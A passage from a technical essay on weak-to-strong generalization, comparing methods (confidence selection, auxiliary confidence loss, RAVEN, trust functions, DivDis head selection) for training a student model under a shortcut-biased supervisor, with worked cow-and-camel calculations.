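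The slope of cross-entropy with respect to u is −1/u, and the slope of the generalized loss is −1/u multiplied by u^q. The last column of the table gives u^q, which measures how strongly the label affects the student compared with ordinary cross-entropy training.

| Student's probability for the weak label | Cross-entropy | Generalized, q = 0.7 | Pull compared with cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
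| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 93% |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 62% |
| 0.10 | 2.30 | 1.14 | 20% |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 1.37 | 4% |

Cross-entropy grows without limit as the student's probability for a label approaches zero, while the generalized loss never exceeds 1/q, or about 1.43 here. A label to which the student gives very low probability therefore has little effect.

This helps if the student is right to reject the label. Suppose a student can see both animal and background, and 80% of the weak labels on conflict photographs follow the background. With cross-entropy, the student would learn to give the background's answer a probability of 0.8. With the generalized loss, the odds become

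(0.8 / 0.2)^(1/(1 − q))

At q = 0.7 the odds are about 102 to 1, or a probability of 0.99. The loss treats the rarer label among similar examples as noise, but for these photographs the rarer label is the correct one.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work found a similar effect with correct labels. Learning from Failure uses the loss to make its first model more biased. Liu and colleagues argue that their case differs because they apply the loss to weak labels and only to the confident examples. Their argument holds only if the selection has already removed most of the conflict examples with wrong labels.

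### Gains over plain fine-tuning

Liu and colleagues used the same frozen networks and four datasets as in their study of plain fine-tuning. They focused on the two situations where their theory predicts the most trouble. In one, the supervisor is trained on the original imbalanced data and labels balanced data for the student. In the other, the supervisor is trained on balanced data and labels imbalanced data. Each situation had 35 combinations of dataset and model pair.

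Average accuracy rose in 67 of the 70 cases. The other three cases all had a biased supervisor, and one of the two models in each was MAE. The table gives the mean improvement over plain fine-tuning in percent.

| Dataset | Both situations: average | Both situations: worst group | Biased supervisor: average | Biased supervisor: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 7.02 | 21.14 | 7.72 | 32.15 |
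| BFFHQ | 4.32 | 3.81 | 3.12 | 3.57 |
| BG-COCO | 7.50 | 7.73 | 4.50 | 3.71 |
| ImageNet-9 | 11.73 | – | 11.23 | – |

These are relative improvements, so a gain of 32.15% would raise a worst-group accuracy of 40% to about 53%, or 60% to about 79%. The same increase in percentage points is a larger relative gain when the starting accuracy is low, so a few students that started low could account for much of the Waterbirds figure. On the other two datasets with a worst group, the gain under a biased supervisor was less than 4%.

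Liu and colleagues removed each part of the method in turn to see which mattered. This table gives the resulting loss in worst-group accuracy, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Biased supervisor: no selection | Biased supervisor: ordinary cross-entropy | Balanced supervisor: no selection | Balanced supervisor: ordinary cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 8.58 | 2.39 | 3.57 | 5.15 |
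| BFFHQ | 3.73 | 1.90 | 2.75 | 4.34 |
| BG-COCO | 5.44 | 1.46 | 6.26 | 3.79 |

Under a biased supervisor, selecting confident examples did most of the work. Under a balanced one, the two parts mattered about equally.

The method needs no group labels for training, but the experiments used some outside information. Liu and colleagues chose the share of examples to keep and the value of q by grid search. When the supervisor was biased and the student's data balanced, they searched only shares up to 60%, a limit that makes sense only if the bias is known. When they needed validation data, they set aside a fifth of the balanced test data. On Waterbirds that is about 360 images with clean labels, half of them conflict examples. If those labels guided the grid search, the method had access to nearly as much clean data as Kirichenko and colleagues used to retrain a last layer directly.

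### What the student learns from confident examples

Liu and colleagues looked at which examples the students were confident about, using two model pairs on three datasets. With a biased supervisor and balanced data, nearly all of these examples had correct weak labels, and almost all came from the majority group, so selecting them removed most of the conflict examples.

They offer two explanations for why this helps. One is that confident examples show all the relevant features clearly, which keeps the student from relying too much on any one of them. This is doubtful when one feature is a shortcut. A sharp photograph of a cow on grass shows both features well, but it doesn't indicate which one makes it a cow. The other explanation comes from their theory, according to which student data is better when its share of conflict examples is close to the supervisor's. The ablations fit this explanation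 better, since selection mattered most when it moved the two shares closer together.

The cow-and-camel example can show how selecting confident examples changes the evidence. We use 500 aligned and 500 conflict photographs, with 4% of the weak labels on aligned photographs wrong at random, and keep the 400 photographs on which the student is most confident. We assume that its confidence reflects how consistent the weak labels are for photographs that look alike to it. The last two columns show how many percentage points better the shortcut rule fits the labels than the intended rule does.

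| Shortcut-following rate (s) | Features the student uses | Photographs kept | Shortcut's lead before | Shortcut's lead after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Animal and background | 400 aligned | 30 | 0 |
| 0.2 | Animal and background | 400 aligned | −30 | 0 |
| 0.8 | Background only | About 200 of each kind | 30 | 30 |
| 1.0 | Animal and background | 400 conflict | 50 | 100 |

In the first row, selection turns situation (b), where most conflict labels follow the shortcut, into situation (a), where there are no conflict examples. This removes the wrong labels but adds no evidence in favour of the animal, so whether the student now uses the animal depends on which feature is easier for it to learn.

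The gains in worst-group accuracy show that many of the real students came to rely less on the shortcut. They probably did not learn anything new about birds or faces, because retraining changed only the heads of their frozen networks. The networks already had the useful features, and training without the wrong labels pushed the heads less towards using the background. A useful control would be to retrain on the same number of randomly chosen aligned examples. If that worked as well, confidence would be useful only for finding aligned examples without group labels.

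In the second row, the supervisor is usually right on conflict photographs, so its labels there support the intended rule, and selection discards that evidence. Just Train Twice gives that evidence more weight, which helps when the supervisor is mildly biased and makes few random errors but can do harm when the supervisor is strongly biased. Someone who doesn't know s can't tell from the weak labels which method to use.

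In the last two rows, the student and supervisor are confidently wrong on the same photographs. A student that ignores the animal is equally confident on aligned and conflict photographs, so its confidence can't distinguish between the two kinds. Selection does worse in the final row because the supervisor follows the background on every conflict photograph but makes occasional random mistakes on aligned ones, which makes its labels more consistent on the conflict photographs. The student is therefore most confident on the conflict photographs, where the labels are wrong, and selection keeps only those.

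For a student that sees both features, and a supervisor with s above one half, confident examples are mainly aligned ones only if

s < 1 − e

where e is the supervisor's error rate on aligned examples. With e at 4%, the limit is 0.96. The method thus relies on the supervisor being inconsistent about conflict examples. The supervisors that Liu and colleagues examined seem to have been inconsistent enough. A person who has always identified cows by the pasture around them might not be.

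### Rewarding the student's own answers

A student can also discount doubtful labels during a single round of training. In 2023, Burns and colleagues proposed an auxiliary confidence loss, which rewards the student for being confident in its own answers even when they contradict the supervisor. EleutherAI, an open-source research group that later tested the idea, writes its simplest form as

(1 − α) × CE(student, weak label) + α × CE(student, student's own answer)

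CE is cross-entropy, and the student's own answer is its current prediction rounded to yes or no. This is the same as training on a weighted average of the supervisor's label and the student's answer.

The loss raised the median performance gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% for the largest student with the smallest supervisor. Smaller students did slightly worse with it than with plain fine-tuning. Burns and colleagues found that the loss worked mainly by making students copy fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. In a few cases, the student's answers matched the correct answers more often than they matched the weak labels it had trained on.

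The loss uses no outside information during training, but Burns and colleagues checked their results against correct labels many times while developing their methods. To limit the effect of these checks, they held out the largest model and about half of the language datasets. They did not test a known shortcut, but in early experiments with artificial errors, the loss could help even when the errors were easy to imitate.

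EleutherAI had much less success with smaller models. It used Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B on 25 datasets and excluded four on which every model was almost perfect. On the remaining 21, students trained with the confidence loss, at α = 0.5, always outperformed their supervisor. The loss beat plain fine-tuning on 16, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.135 in one test and 0.079 in another). EleutherAI estimates that models of these sizes fall in a range where Burns and colleagues also saw little effect, so this doesn't contradict the earlier result.

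The other changes that EleutherAI tried did not consistently help either. One reversed the selection by Liu and colleagues, training only on examples the student was unsure about. Another, closer to their selection, fitted simple classifiers to the strong model's internal activations and dropped the 10% of examples where these disagreed most with the weak labels. Students trained on the remaining examples did worse than those trained on all of them. Removing doubtful labels therefore does not reliably help by itself, at least when no known shortcut causes the errors.

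For a student that faces a shortcut, the effect of the confidence loss depends on where it starts. Suppose s = 0.8, α = 0.5 and the student treats all conflict photographs alike. If it currently goes by the animal, the average training target gives the correct label a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.6, so the student has reason to stay with the animal. If it currently goes by the background, the target gives the shortcut's label a weight of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 = 0.9, and it stays with the background. A student that starts with the right rule can keep it whenever

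α > 1 − 1/(2s)

which is 0.375 here. Plain fine-tuning, where α is 0, would pull the same student towards the background. The loss can protect a good initial rule from a biased supervisor, but it protects a bad one just as well. EleutherAI makes a related point about retraining a student repeatedly on its own labels, which may lead it to whatever rule it finds most salient, whether or not that rule has anything to do with the task.

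Liu and colleagues did test the confidence loss with a shortcut, using Waterbirds and a biased supervisor. Their own method's mean relative improvement was higher than the confidence loss's by 5.90 percentage points for average accuracy and 3.41 points for worst-group accuracy. Subtracting these from the gains reported above implies that the confidence loss improved average accuracy by about 1.8% and worst-group accuracy by about 28.7%. So most of the worst-group gain on Waterbirds was possible without dropping any examples. This would make sense if the students' pretrained features already favoured the birds, so that the students only needed to rely somewhat less on the weak labels.

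### Combining several supervisors

The methods so far use the student's own confidence to assess the labels. A second supervisor with different faults could also provide evidence. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that when the data change, a student trained by plain fine-tuning often performs worse than its supervisors. Their method, RAVEN, trains the student on several weak models and learns how much weight to give each one. It outperformed the alternatives by more than 30% on tasks outside the original distribution, and it gave more weight to the more accurate supervisors. The experiments covered images, text and human preferences.

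RAVEN gets its additional information from the variety among its supervisors. The reported tests cover changes in the data generally, not a shortcut that every supervisor shares with the student. With a shared shortcut, combining supervisors could produce labels that follow it more often than any single supervisor does. For example, if three supervisors each independently follow the background on 80% of conflict photographs, their majority vote follows it on 89.6%.

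One supervisor that labels photographs by the animal would help, but only if it received enough weight. Suppose it is right on 90% of photographs, whatever the background. On the original 1,000 photographs, of which 50 are conflict examples, the biased supervisor is right 92.2% of the time and so appears more reliable. With equal numbers of aligned and conflict photographs, the biased supervisor's accuracy falls to 58%, while the other's stays at 90%. Weighting supervisors by accuracy therefore helps against a shortcut only if accuracy is measured on data with plenty of conflict examples.

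*DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) also uses agreement between supervisors, here to judge individual steps in a model's reasoning about biology. It measures whether several automatic labellers agree about a step and whether they agree about similar steps. The labellers draw on the correct final answers, which is substantial outside information. Labellers that all shared a shortcut would also agree about the affected examples and their neighbours, but the study did not test that case.

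Chan and colleagues aim to sample equal shares of four patterns of agreement, rather than simply keeping the labels with the most agreement. They found that training mainly on easy examples, where agreement is trivial, hindered the student, and so did training mainly on noise. This is another reason to be cautious about keeping only confident examples, although their task is very different from recognising animals.

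### Learning when to believe the supervisor

In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small separate network, the trust function, to predict whether a weak label is correct. Its input is the supervisor's internal activations at the end of the supervisor's answer. They train it on a source dataset with correct labels, then use it to score the supervisor's labels on new data. The student trains only on the labels with the highest scores.

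For general-knowledge questions, the trust function was trained on one multiple-choice test and also worked on five others. With a 1-billion-parameter supervisor and a 13-billion-parameter student from the OLMo2 family, the student's average accuracy was 74.7% when it was trained on randomly chosen weak labels, 75.1% on the labels in which the supervisor was most confident, and 80.9% on labels selected by the trust function. Training on the same number of correct labels gave 81.2%. On chess puzzles, students trained with the trust function did significantly better in four of eight cases than students trained on the dataset's own solutions.

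The supervisor's activations evidently contain information about its mistakes that its stated confidence does not. But the trust function needs correct labels from a related task, and it became less reliable when Uzunoğlu and colleagues applied it to a different type of task, such as chess after multiple-choice questions. It also gave higher scores to easier puzzles. Training on equally easy puzzles chosen without the trust scores gave smaller students some of the benefit but larger students none, so puzzle difficulty explains only part of the success.

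Uzunoğlu and colleagues did not include a known shortcut in their main experiments, and they warn that automatic selection could amplify biases in the supervisor's internal representations. Suppose that, on the original 1,000 photographs, the trust function learns to accept a label whenever it matches the background. It would correctly accept or reject 950 of the labels. It would accept 952, of which 95.8% are correct, close to the 95% to 98% they report for three of their four tests. But it would accept all 40 mistakes caused by the shortcut and reject the 10 correct labels on conflict photographs.

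A limit on the overall error rate would not expose this problem. Uzunoğlu and colleagues suggest using a small set of clean labels from the target data to choose a cutoff that keeps the share of wrong labels below a limit, such as 10%. In the example, only 4.2% of the accepted labels are wrong, so they would pass this check if the random sample were large enough.

Clean labels on many conflict photographs would push the trust function to use something other than the background, but it can use only the information in the supervisor's activations. If the supervisor cannot recognise the animal at all, its activations are much the same for a cow on sand as for a camel on sand, so the trust function cannot identify which "camel" label is wrong.

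## Choosing between students when the judge shares the bias

Suppose the training has worked and produced two students from the same weak labels, one that sorts photographs by the animal and another that sorts them by the background. If the only judge who can choose between them is the weak supervisor, or a person with the same bias, that bias can affect the choice as it did the labels.

### How DivDis picks a head

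Lee and colleagues describe three ways to choose among the heads that DivDis has trained. Active querying looks for the target examples on which the heads differ most. For each example x it computes

Σ_{i≠j} |f_i(x) − f_j(x)|

and someone labels the m examples with the highest totals. The head that is most accurate on those labels wins. Lee and colleagues use two heads and 16 labels by default.

Random querying uses labels for a random subset of the target data. People can label these examples before training because the selection doesn't depend on the heads, but many of the labels don't help identify the better head. On images that join a digit to a vehicle, active querying found the better head with one label, while random querying did so with 32.

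Inspection needs no target labels. Grad-CAM produces a heat map of the parts of an image that influenced a prediction. Two heads may give the same answer on a source photograph but respond to different parts of it, and a person can check each head's map against the part that should matter.

Lee and colleagues also prove a bound on the number of random labels needed. If there are N heads and the best one's error rate is lower than the next one's by Δ, then

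m = 2 (ln 2N − ln δ) / Δ²

labels are enough to pick the best head with probability at least 1 − δ. Take the animal head and the background head, with correct labels and δ = 0.05. When 5% of the photographs are conflict examples, Δ is 0.05 and the bound is about 3,500 labels. With equal numbers of aligned and conflict photographs it falls to 36, and with conflict photographs alone to 9. The bound is cautious, since one correctly labelled conflict photograph would separate these two heads. Labels on aligned photographs contribute nothing, because the heads agree there.

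### Sixteen labels from a biased judge

Our supervisor is least reliable on the most informative photographs. It is right on 96% of aligned photographs but 20% of conflict photographs, and active querying would ask it only about the conflict ones.

Each label on a conflict photograph is a vote for one of the two students. A judge with shortcut-following rate s votes for the background student with probability s. If the votes are independent, the chance that the animal student gets more than half of n votes is

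Σ_{k > n/2} C(n, k) (1 − s)^k s^(n−k)

| Judge's shortcut-following rate (s) | 1 label | 16 labels | 64 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.0015 | below 0.000001 |

More labels make the right choice more likely when s is below one half, but the wrong choice more likely when it is above. Lee and colleagues' bound implies the same. If the judge has s = 0.8, the background head has an error rate of 0.2 against the judge's labels on conflict photographs and the animal head 0.8, so 25 labels are enough to be 95% sure of choosing the background head. These are calculations rather than experimental results, because Lee and colleagues selected their heads with the benchmarks' own labels.

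Independence is a strong assumption, because a judge who misreads one cow on sand will probably misread others like it. In the extreme case, the judge relies on the same feature in all 16 photographs, and the 16 labels give no more information than one. The chance of picking the animal student is then 0.6 at s = 0.4, instead of 0.72, and 0.2 at s = 0.8. Active querying could also make s higher than average, because the heads differ most where both are very confident, and those photographs may tend to have conspicuous backgrounds.

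Random querying doesn't avoid the bias. Labels on aligned photographs affect both heads' scores equally, so the choice still depends on the conflict photographs, and a random sample includes fewer of those. If 5% of the photographs are conflict examples, a random 16 will include none about 44% of the time, and the heads will tie.

Replacing the judge with held-out weak labels doesn't help either, since the background student fits those better. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) proposes a selection method that uses no labels, which is to choose, among flexible models, the one whose predictions change least when it is trained on different parts of the data. The paper warns that if the training labels are wrong more often in one direction, every candidate learns the same shifted boundary. Neither the candidates' consensus nor validation on equally noisy labels can reveal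 this shift. With cows and camels, choosing the most stable model could even favour the wrong student, because a model will probably learn an easy shortcut the same way each time.

### Two worlds with the same unlabelled data

No amount of unlabelled data can replace a reliable judge here. Li and Cai show why using an example with numerical labels and squared error.

Each input has three independent coordinates, u, z and v, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability. There are two supervisors:

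g₁ = 2u + z + v

g₂ = −2u + z − v

The student is linear and can use u and z but not v. It learns the part of a supervisor's labels that it can represent, so training on the two supervisors' labels gives the students s₁ = 2u + z and s₂ = −2u + z. The correct label is ½u + v in world A and −½u − v in world B. The inputs, the supervisors' labels and the students are the same in both worlds. The table gives the mean squared errors.

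| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |

Student 1 is the better choice in world A and student 2 in world B. A selection rule that uses only unlabelled data must behave the same way in both worlds, so it can't be right in both. Averaging the two students equally is the safest option and gives an error of 2.25 in either world. Someone who knew which world they were in could reduce the error to 2 by putting a weight of 5/8 on the better student. Li and Cai prove that, without clean labels, no procedure for choosing the weights can guarantee an expected error less than 0.25 above what that person would get.

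Averaging is less useful with cows and camels. The two students give opposite answers on a conflict photograph, so their average is a tie, and we can't use it to tell whether the animal is a cow.

The example also shows why comparing supervisors is not enough. Both add z to their labels, although z is not part of the correct label in either world. Subtracting one supervisor's labels from the other's cancels this shared mistake and leaves 4u + 2v. Li and Cai prove that, in general, disagreements reveal how each supervisor's error differs from the average error, but not the average error itself. If two supervisors both call a cow on sand a camel because of the sand, comparing their answers won't reveal the mistake.

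Having at least three supervisors helps if we assume that each one's label is a multiple of the correct label plus an error that is uncorrelated with the students trained on the others' labels. Unlabelled data then determine everything needed to weight the supervisors except one number. However, a shared shortcut violates this assumption, and Li and Cai point out that the assumption cannot be tested with unlabelled data.

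The theory covers linear students with squared loss, and all the experiments are synthetic. The impossibility result is still relevant to other students, because one pair of indistinguishable cases is enough to show that no rule always works. The cow-and-camel labels give such a pair, since the same 1,000 labels could have come from a supervisor whose real task was sorting landscapes. The results on how many clean labels are needed are more specific to the linear case.

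### What clean labels cost and what they buy

A small amount of information is missing. If f is the correct label, then for any two students

error of s₁ − error of s₂ = mean of s₁² − mean of s₂² − 2 × mean of f(s₁ − s₂)

We can compute the means of s₁² and s₂² from unlabelled data, so the only unknown is the mean of f(s₁ − s₂). Examples on which the students agree contribute nothing to this mean. In the two-world example, it is 2 in world A and −2 in world B, so we only need enough clean labels to distinguish those two values.

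With m supervisors there are at most m − 1 such unknowns, however many features the student has. Li and Cai show that choosing weights with n random clean labels costs, on average, no more than

v₀² (m − 1) / n

compared with the best weights, where v₀² is an upper limit on the average squared label. In the two-world example v₀² is 2.25, so ten clean labels already guarantee an expected loss below the 0.25 that is unavoidable without them.

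Deciding whether training on a supervisor's labels improves on the supervisor is a separate problem, and the number of labels it requires grows with 1/γ², where γ is the size of the gain or loss to detect. The requirement can also grow with the number of supervisors. In one simulation, Li and Cai increased the number of supervisors from 2 to 256 and required all the decisions to be correct at least 90% of the time. When the statistical question was the same for every supervisor, about 100 to 110 labels were enough throughout. When the questions were independent, the number of labels needed rose from 175 to 749.

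Someone with clean labels could also ignore the weak supervisors and train on those labels directly. In Li and Cai's model with normally distributed features, choosing among weakly supervised students is better until n reaches roughly

σ² (d_eff − d) / R

Here σ² is the noise in the clean labels, and d_eff measures how many directions the student would have to learn from them. d is the number of unknowns in the choice, and R is how far the best mixture of students falls short of what the student could represent. With σ² = 1, d_eff = 100, d = 1 and R = 0.1, the advantage lasts up to about 990 clean labels.

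R is the important quantity for a shortcut. If one of the candidates follows the animal, R is near zero and a few labels help a lot. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that DivDis with 4 target labels did better than retraining with 128. If all the candidates follow the background or the time of day, R is large. Selection can't produce a good student in that case, so the clean labels are better used for training.

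These estimates assume that clean labels come from randomly drawn examples, which may miss the cases that matter. If a group makes up a fraction p of the data, n random examples will miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The smallest group in Waterbirds makes up 56 of 4,795 training images, so 100 random examples would miss it 31% of the time. If we already have two candidate students, we can avoid most of the wasted labels by labeling examples on which they disagree.

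Using only labels on conflict examples can also favor a student that relies on the shortcut in reverse. A student that calls every animal on sand a cow and every animal on grass a camel would be right on every conflict photograph. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026), which studies shortcuts in preference training for language models, notes this problem with tests that reverse the usual correlation, so it also tests models on data where the shortcut carries no information. Heads that fit their source labels, as in DivDis, can't reverse the shortcut on aligned photographs. But D-BAT with a heavy penalty, or a penalty for agreeing with the supervisor, could produce a student that does, so the check should include aligned examples too.

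Clean labels can come from knowing how a photograph was made, without a better judge of photographs. A photographer who takes a cow to the beach knows it's a cow without recognising it in the picture. Such labels are harder to get when nobody can create examples with known answers, which is the situation that motivated weak-to-strong research.

### Misfit tells us the gain, not the best student

An earlier theorem might seem to offer a way around clean labels. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* defines the misfit as the mean squared difference between the student's predictions and the supervisor's, which anyone can measure on unlabelled data. The theorem requires two conditions. The student must fit the weak labels as closely as possible using a convex set of functions, meaning that the set contains every weighted average of its members, and the correct rule must be in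 that set. Then

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

The proof uses a triangle whose corners are the supervisor, the student and the truth. The student is the point in the set closest to the supervisor. Since the truth is also in the set, the angle at the student's corner is at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from supervisor to truth is therefore at least the sum of the other two squared distances. For a linear student the angle is exactly 90 degrees, so the gain equals the misfit, as Li and Cai derive from their own result. The paper also proves a version with extra error terms for finite data and a correct rule that the student can only approximate.

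In the two-world example, the truth depends on v, so the student can't represent it and can do worse than its supervisor even though its misfit is positive. But a problem remains even when the theorem's conditions hold.

Take the earlier student that sees both animal and background and fits weak labels by least squares. The labels are +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, with s = 0.8 and no mistakes on aligned photographs. The student can represent the correct rule. On a conflict photograph of a cow, it predicts 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. The errors on conflict photographs are:

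| | Mean squared error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 3.20 | 20% |
| Student | 2.56 | 0% |

The misfit on these photographs is 0.64, exactly equal to the improvement in squared error. The theorem holds, yet the student classifies every conflict photograph by its background. Its squared error fell because its wrong predictions are less extreme than its supervisor's, which makes no difference to someone who has to act on the answer "cow" or "camel".

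Li and Cai also show that knowing all the gains is not always enough to determine which mixture of students is best. A gain may be large only because the supervisor was bad. In world A of their example, student 2 improves on its supervisor by 3 and student 1 does worse than its supervisor by 1, but student 1 has about half the error of student 2.

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* suggests a better way to choose between students of different weak models, which is to subtract each student's misfit from its weak model's error and pick the student with the smallest difference. This difference estimates the student's own error, but calculating it requires the weak model's true error, which again has to come from clean labels.

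### Preferring the student that departs from its supervisor

If both students have the same supervisor, the supervisor's error is the same for both, so the theorem might seem to support choosing the student that disagrees with the supervisor more. Like the agreement penalty, this rule selects the animal student when s is above one half and the background student when s is below one half.

The theorem doesn't support such a comparison. It applies to a student that is the best fit within a set containing the truth, but the background student is the best fit only within a set that excludes the animal.

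A preference for departure is reasonable when there is independent evidence that s is above one half, such as an audit of the same supervisor on a similar task. Without such evidence, someone would have to estimate s by checking clean labels on conflict photographs. They could use those labels to choose between the students directly, so the preference would add nothing.

### A judge with a different bias

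A second judge is useful if its mistakes have a different cause from the first judge's. If it is right on 90% of photographs whatever the background, and its mistakes are independent, 16 labels on conflict photographs would give the animal student a majority with probability above 0.999. A judge that still follows the background, but less often, helps much less. At s = 0.4, it takes nearly 70 labels to reach a 95% chance of choosing the right student.

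*Chain-of-Models* (2026) tested a related idea with language models that judge answers. One model gives a verdict and another, the auditor, checks it. The biases came from features such as an appeal to authority or a claim that most people prefer one answer. Choosing the auditor separately for each type of bias gave an average accuracy of 0.884, compared with 0.824 for always using GPT-4o as the auditor and 0.805 for a single judge with no audit.

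That gain depended on outside information. The selection rule assumes the type of bias is known, and the researchers used 25 labelled calibration examples for each combination of bias and dataset. The test sets were equally small. In the cows and camels example, 25 clean labels on conflict photographs would be more than enough to choose the student without an auditor. Calibrating an auditor makes more sense if it will make many such choices.

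A more capable judge is not necessarily less biased. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant correlation between the quality of a language model and how strongly it favours or disfavours its own outputs as a judge. Self-preference differs from the shortcut features considered here, but the finding agrees with Goel and colleagues' evidence that stronger models tend to make more similar mistakes. If two judges choose different students, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement does not show which, and judges that choose the same student may share the shortcut.

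### Errors that go one way

Sometimes the direction of the supervisor's errors is known. In measurement tampering, Daniels and colleagues used that direction to pick the stricter head without clean labels.

An equivalent rule could work for the animals if the only conflict photographs were cows on sand. The animal head would predict "cow" on these photographs and the background head would predict "camel", so someone who knew this could keep the head that predicts "cow" more often. If the data also included an equal number of camels on grass, the rule couldn't distinguish between the heads, and with more camels on grass than cows on sand, it would select the background head.

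This rule can be more reliable than a vote by a biased judge because it doesn't depend on s. However, a head that labels difficult but honest outcomes "bad" would also pass the test, since the rule rewards strictness without checking whether the strict answers are true.

### Looking at what each student uses

Inspection has one advantage over labelling because a judge may know which feature should matter without using it reliably. Someone who glances at the pasture and says "cow" would probably still agree that the label should depend on the animal. If one student's heat map covered the animal and the other's covered the grass, that person could choose the right student despite having a high s.

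Lee and colleagues demonstrated this on the joined images, where one head responded to the digit and the other to the vehicle. The difference was clear in all seven of their example images. They also suggest automating the comparison for photographs that already have outlines or boxes around the objects. A program could measure how much of each heat map falls on the animal, with the outlines or boxes serving as outside information in place of clean labels.

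The demonstration was an easy case, because the digit and the vehicle occupied separate halves of the image and the researchers knew which half mattered. A person who believes that pasture is good evidence for a cow would choose the wrong map. In other cases both features affect the same part of the image. The time of day, for example, changes the light on the animal. A feature can also switch between the two from image to image, as in Le and colleagues' skin lesion networks, so a map that looks right on one photograph may be misleading about the next. Daniels and colleagues consider current interpretability methods far from reliable at showing how a network behaves on unfamiliar data, and conflict photographs are unfamiliar to a student trained on aligned ones.
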